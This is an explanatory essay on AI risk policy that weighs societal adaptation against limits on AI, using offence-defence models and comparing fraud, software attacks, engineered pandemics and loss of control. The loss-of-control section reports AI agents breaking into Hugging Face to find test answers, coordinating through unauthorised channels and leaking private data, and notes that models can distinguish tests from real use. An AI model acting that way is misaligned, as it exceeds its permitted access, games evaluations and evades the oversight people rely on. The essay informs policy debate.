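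Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants to speed up technologies that favour defence, such as secure software and cleaner indoor air. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he called this "d/acc", short for defensive or decentralised acceleration. He prefers defences that need no central authority, because he also fears concentrated power. In a 2025 follow-up, he supported legal liability for AI harms. If liability proved too weak, he favoured being able to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment.

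### Both together

Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to limits. They recommend that companies release their most advanced systems in stages, so that society has time to prepare. They think rules for whichever models are most advanced at the time may remain workable after rules for models at a fixed level of capability have failed.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes no policy recommendations, but it treats model safeguards and societal resilience as parts of the same task. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may lock in measures that don't work, while those that wait may leave people unprotected.

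Some measures avoid much of this dilemma because they help whichever view of AI is right. Narayanan and Kapoor list early-warning systems, more technical expertise in government and protection for whistleblowers. Most spending on adaptation should therefore be acceptable to all sides, though they admit that other measures they favour, such as promoting open-weight models, could make a superintelligence harder to control. It is harder to agree on whether society also needs lasting restrictions.

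### Limits first

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Out of billions of people, a few would have used one, and no city could have defended itself.

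Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological progress will eventually make such devastation extremely likely unless the world becomes much better at policing and global governance. He doesn't claim to have proved this. His possible responses include slowing dangerous technologies and, in the extreme, watching everyone closely enough to stop an attack before it happens, though he recognises that such surveillance could enable tyranny. That gives people who fear a black ball a strong reason to look for less drastic defences first, but he also explains why those defences might not exist.

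Other supporters of limits are more worried about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that developers can't reliably control the goals of such a system. They also think it would defeat any human attempt to stop it, so developers wouldn't get a second try. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, also argues that governance and technical work on alignment are urgent.

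In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would put this view into US law. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development, Reason reported in November. Sanders has since called AI a "national emergency", according to Newsweek. The 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, whose signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, had called for a similar prohibition until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and the public strongly supported building it.

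A ban would have to bind every country able to build such a system. But there are far fewer such countries than people who could misuse an ordinary model, so the practical objections to nonproliferation are weaker here.

### Whether defence keeps up with attack

The offence-defence balance describes how easily attackers succeed for a given effort on each side. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked how it changes when both sides do more, as they can with better AI. In their model of software attacks, a system has a fixed number of undiscovered flaws. Attackers and defenders each find some at random, and attackers can use only those that defenders have missed:

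usable flaws = flaws attackers find × (1 − share of all flaws that defenders find)

If attackers and defenders each find 10 of a system's 100 flaws, they will rarely find the same ones, so attackers can use about nine. If each finds 50, attackers can use 25. If each finds 90, the number drops back to nine. More searching therefore favours attackers at first and defenders later.

The model assumes that defenders fix everything they find. The last column of this table extends it to a case where they fix only half.

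| Flaws each side finds, out of 100 | Usable if defenders fix all they find | Usable if they fix half |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50 | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90 | 9 | 49.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 50 |

In this extended model, attackers keep gaining from better AI unless defenders fix more than half of the flaws they find. By November, maintainers had patched only 12% of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported, although companies did much better with their own code. Whether AI helps attackers or defenders could therefore depend on funding for repairs.

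The model also assumes that no new flaws are introduced over time, which is optimistic for defenders, and that the two sides search independently. If both used similar AI tools and tended to find the same flaws, defenders would do better than the table shows.

In some kinds of conflict, defence doesn't catch up. Garfinkel and Dafoe think missile defence probably always gets harder as both sides expand their arsenals. Each interceptor may miss, so if the attacker fires ten times as many missiles and the defender fires ten times as many interceptors, about ten times as many missiles get through. To reverse this, the defender would have to fill the sky with interceptors, which would get in one another's way.

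#### Evidence from 2026

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared large US firms that had early access to Claude Mythos Preview with Chinese firms that Anthropic's terms exclude. Relative to the Chinese firms, the firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed. Vendors took no longer than before to fix reported flaws, but this finding excludes the large backlog of undisclosed ones.

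The extra disclosures don't appear to have helped attackers. The share of flaws exploited within a month fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%. But the number exploited didn't change relative to large firms outside China, so some of the fall may reflect a larger number of harmless disclosures. Mosk calls the decline suggestive and couldn't observe whether users installed the fixes.

These results show what happens when defenders have a better model than attackers. Garfinkel and Dafoe asked what happens when both sides improve. Mosk's data provide little evidence on that question because they end only a few weeks after comparable open-weight models appeared.

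*Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) compares how well AI agents attack and repair the same software flaws. In five software environments whose flaws weren't public, agents scored higher at repair in two and at attack in three. On 209 publicly known memory flaws, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 201 attacks and 178 repairs, while Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in 167 and 120. An older model, GPT-5.3-Codex, did slightly better at repair than at attack, though the difference could be due to chance.

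Even after the defender had blocked one attack, another worked in 92 of 524 later tests, or about 18%. The researchers chose software they knew well, so the figures may not apply to software in general. Still, this is a good reason to pay for retests as well as patches.

Other researchers are pessimistic about the near future. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) cites predictions that AI agents will help attackers more than defenders, and proposes that defenders use agents to attack their own systems before attackers do. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) describes defenders as overwhelmed but says defensive AI could restore the balance in the long run.

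*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) warns that poorly funded organisations with old systems may fall behind even if defenders win on average. A small hospital, for example, gains little when a company like Microsoft has the advantage over its attackers.

### Whether defences arrive in time

Suppose a defence takes 24 months to build, and the capability it guards against spreads six months after it first appears. If work starts on the day the capability appears, society is exposed for 18 months. Delaying the spread by six months reduces the exposure to 12 months. Predicting the capability a year ahead and starting work then would alone reduce it to six months, and doing both would eliminate it.

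Temporary limits on AI and adaptation funding make each other more valuable. A six-month delay that seriously hampers researchers and businesses may be worthwhile if a defence is nearly ready. If nobody is building one, the delay mostly postpones the harm. Kapoor and Narayanan are probably right that restrictions on a given AI capability gain only months, but the Glasswing firms found thousands of serious flaws in that much time.

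Some defences, such as tested backups and stored masks, don't depend on predicting the exact threat. Preparing for a superintelligence is much harder, because nobody knows what it could do.

### Whether society can recover from mistakes

People usually adapt to a technology after it has hurt someone. In their second essay, Kapoor and Narayanan recall that early internet worms caused billions of dollars in damage and that 15-year-olds could take down major websites. Companies responded with better browsers, automated testing and faster patching, and this worked because the victims survived the early attacks.

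Bostrom's argument concerns harms that would leave too few survivors to learn from them. The risk of such harms depends heavily on how many people are able to cause them. Suppose each person who can make a weapon of mass destruction has a 0.1% chance of trying to use it in a given year, and society's defences stop 99% of attempts.

| People with access | Expected successful attacks a year |
|---|---|
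| 10 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 |

With a million people, bringing the rate back to that in the first row would require defences to stop about 99.99999% of attempts. Few real defences come close. Even imperfect limits on access could therefore be very valuable for the most destructive capabilities. By contrast, society can tolerate thousands of successful frauds while it improves its defences.

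### Four threats compared

The answers to these three questions differ by threat. Garfinkel and Dafoe left phishing and pathogen attacks for later work, so parts of this comparison are based on judgement.

| Threat | Can defence keep up? | Can it arrive in time? | Can society recover? | Useful role for limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Probably, if banks check payments | Mostly | Usually | Small |
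| Software attacks | Only if owners install most fixes | Partly | Usually, with backups | Gaining months |
| Engineered pandemics | Uncertain | Only if built beforehand | Not from the deaths | Large and lasting |
| Loss of control | Probably not against a superintelligence | Unknown | Perhaps not | Essential if superintelligence is possible |

Fraud filters for email, like missile defences, have to stop a larger share of attacks as the number of attacks grows. If AI lets criminals send ten times as many messages, a filter that stopped 90% has to stop 99% to keep losses the same. Banks have an advantage because a criminal still has to get the money out. A bank that delays large payments to new recipients can stop the fraud however convincing the message was.

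Fraud is the threat where adaptation comes closest to replacing limits on AI, because money can compensate someone who has lost their savings, even though it can't prevent every loss. Limits can do little against fraud, since models that write convincing emails are already widely available. More funding could pay for shared warnings between banks, help for victims and better statistics. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that there is still little systematic data on how common and severe AI-enabled scams are.

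**Software attacks.** Added money would help most by paying people to repair flaws and install the fixes. It could also redirect independent researchers, who earn rewards for reporting flaws. Mosk found that after the launch, researchers who had specialised in the Glasswing firms' software reported 57% fewer flaws in it than before, and about two and a half times as many in software from other firms outside China. Some of the decline may have begun earlier, but the shift suggests that a fund offering rewards for flaws in hospital or water-utility software could attract skilled people fairly quickly.

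Even with ample funding, defenders can't replace every old machine within a few months or guarantee that a power grid survives a coordinated attack, so temporary limits on the most capable hacking models are still useful. Permanent limits would probably fail as similar models spread, and they would deprive defenders of good tools.

**Engineered pandemics.** Narayanan and Kapoor say that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than it is an internet risk, even though attackers can get information from both. An attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and society can make each of these harder to obtain. This is a strong argument for screening DNA orders and controlling dangerous materials, however AI develops.

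But the comparison with the internet understates what AI may add. The comparison relies partly on the need for practical skill as a barrier. GPT-5.5's results on SecureBio's virology test make that barrier look less dependable, though good test answers don't prove that a novice could make a virus.

More funding for screening, early warning, masks and clean air could prevent many deaths, including from natural outbreaks. It can't guarantee that every supplier screens its orders, or that everyone gets a vaccine in the first weeks of an outbreak. Since a single released pathogen could spread worldwide, AI developers should also withhold the most dangerous biological help from the general public for as long as they can. This would hinder some scientists' work, though giving vetted scientists access could reduce the problem.

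**Loss of control.** OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 to look for answers to a test. Heldt and colleagues report that the agents coordinated through unauthorised channels and copied private data into a public dataset. Better security would help against agents like these, and people could investigate and repair the damage. Funders can also pay for manual backups in essential services, independent investigations, and human checks on important decisions.

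Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment, where an AI's aims differ disastrously from what people intended, the most speculative risk they discuss. They expect developers to find and fix deceptive behaviour during testing, and organisations to withhold power from systems that haven't proved reliable. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that more models can now distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities may go undetected before release.

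Most adaptation to a superintelligence would depend on humans still being able to carry it out. Bernardi and colleagues suggest removing harmful AI decision-makers from power, for example, but a superintelligence might be able to prevent that. They also suggest investing heavily in making AI act as people wish. That is sensible, but it changes the AI, so it isn't adaptation by their definition.

How much to rely on limits depends partly on how soon AI might start improving itself rapidly. Kapoor and colleagues plan to test this by giving AI agents long, open-ended research projects. Expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' first papers, even though AI has progressed quickly on problems whose answers are easy to check. If later papers are good enough to speed up AI research, governments may have little time left to agree on limits. They would therefore need to work out how to verify and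 enforce a pause before they know whether they need one.
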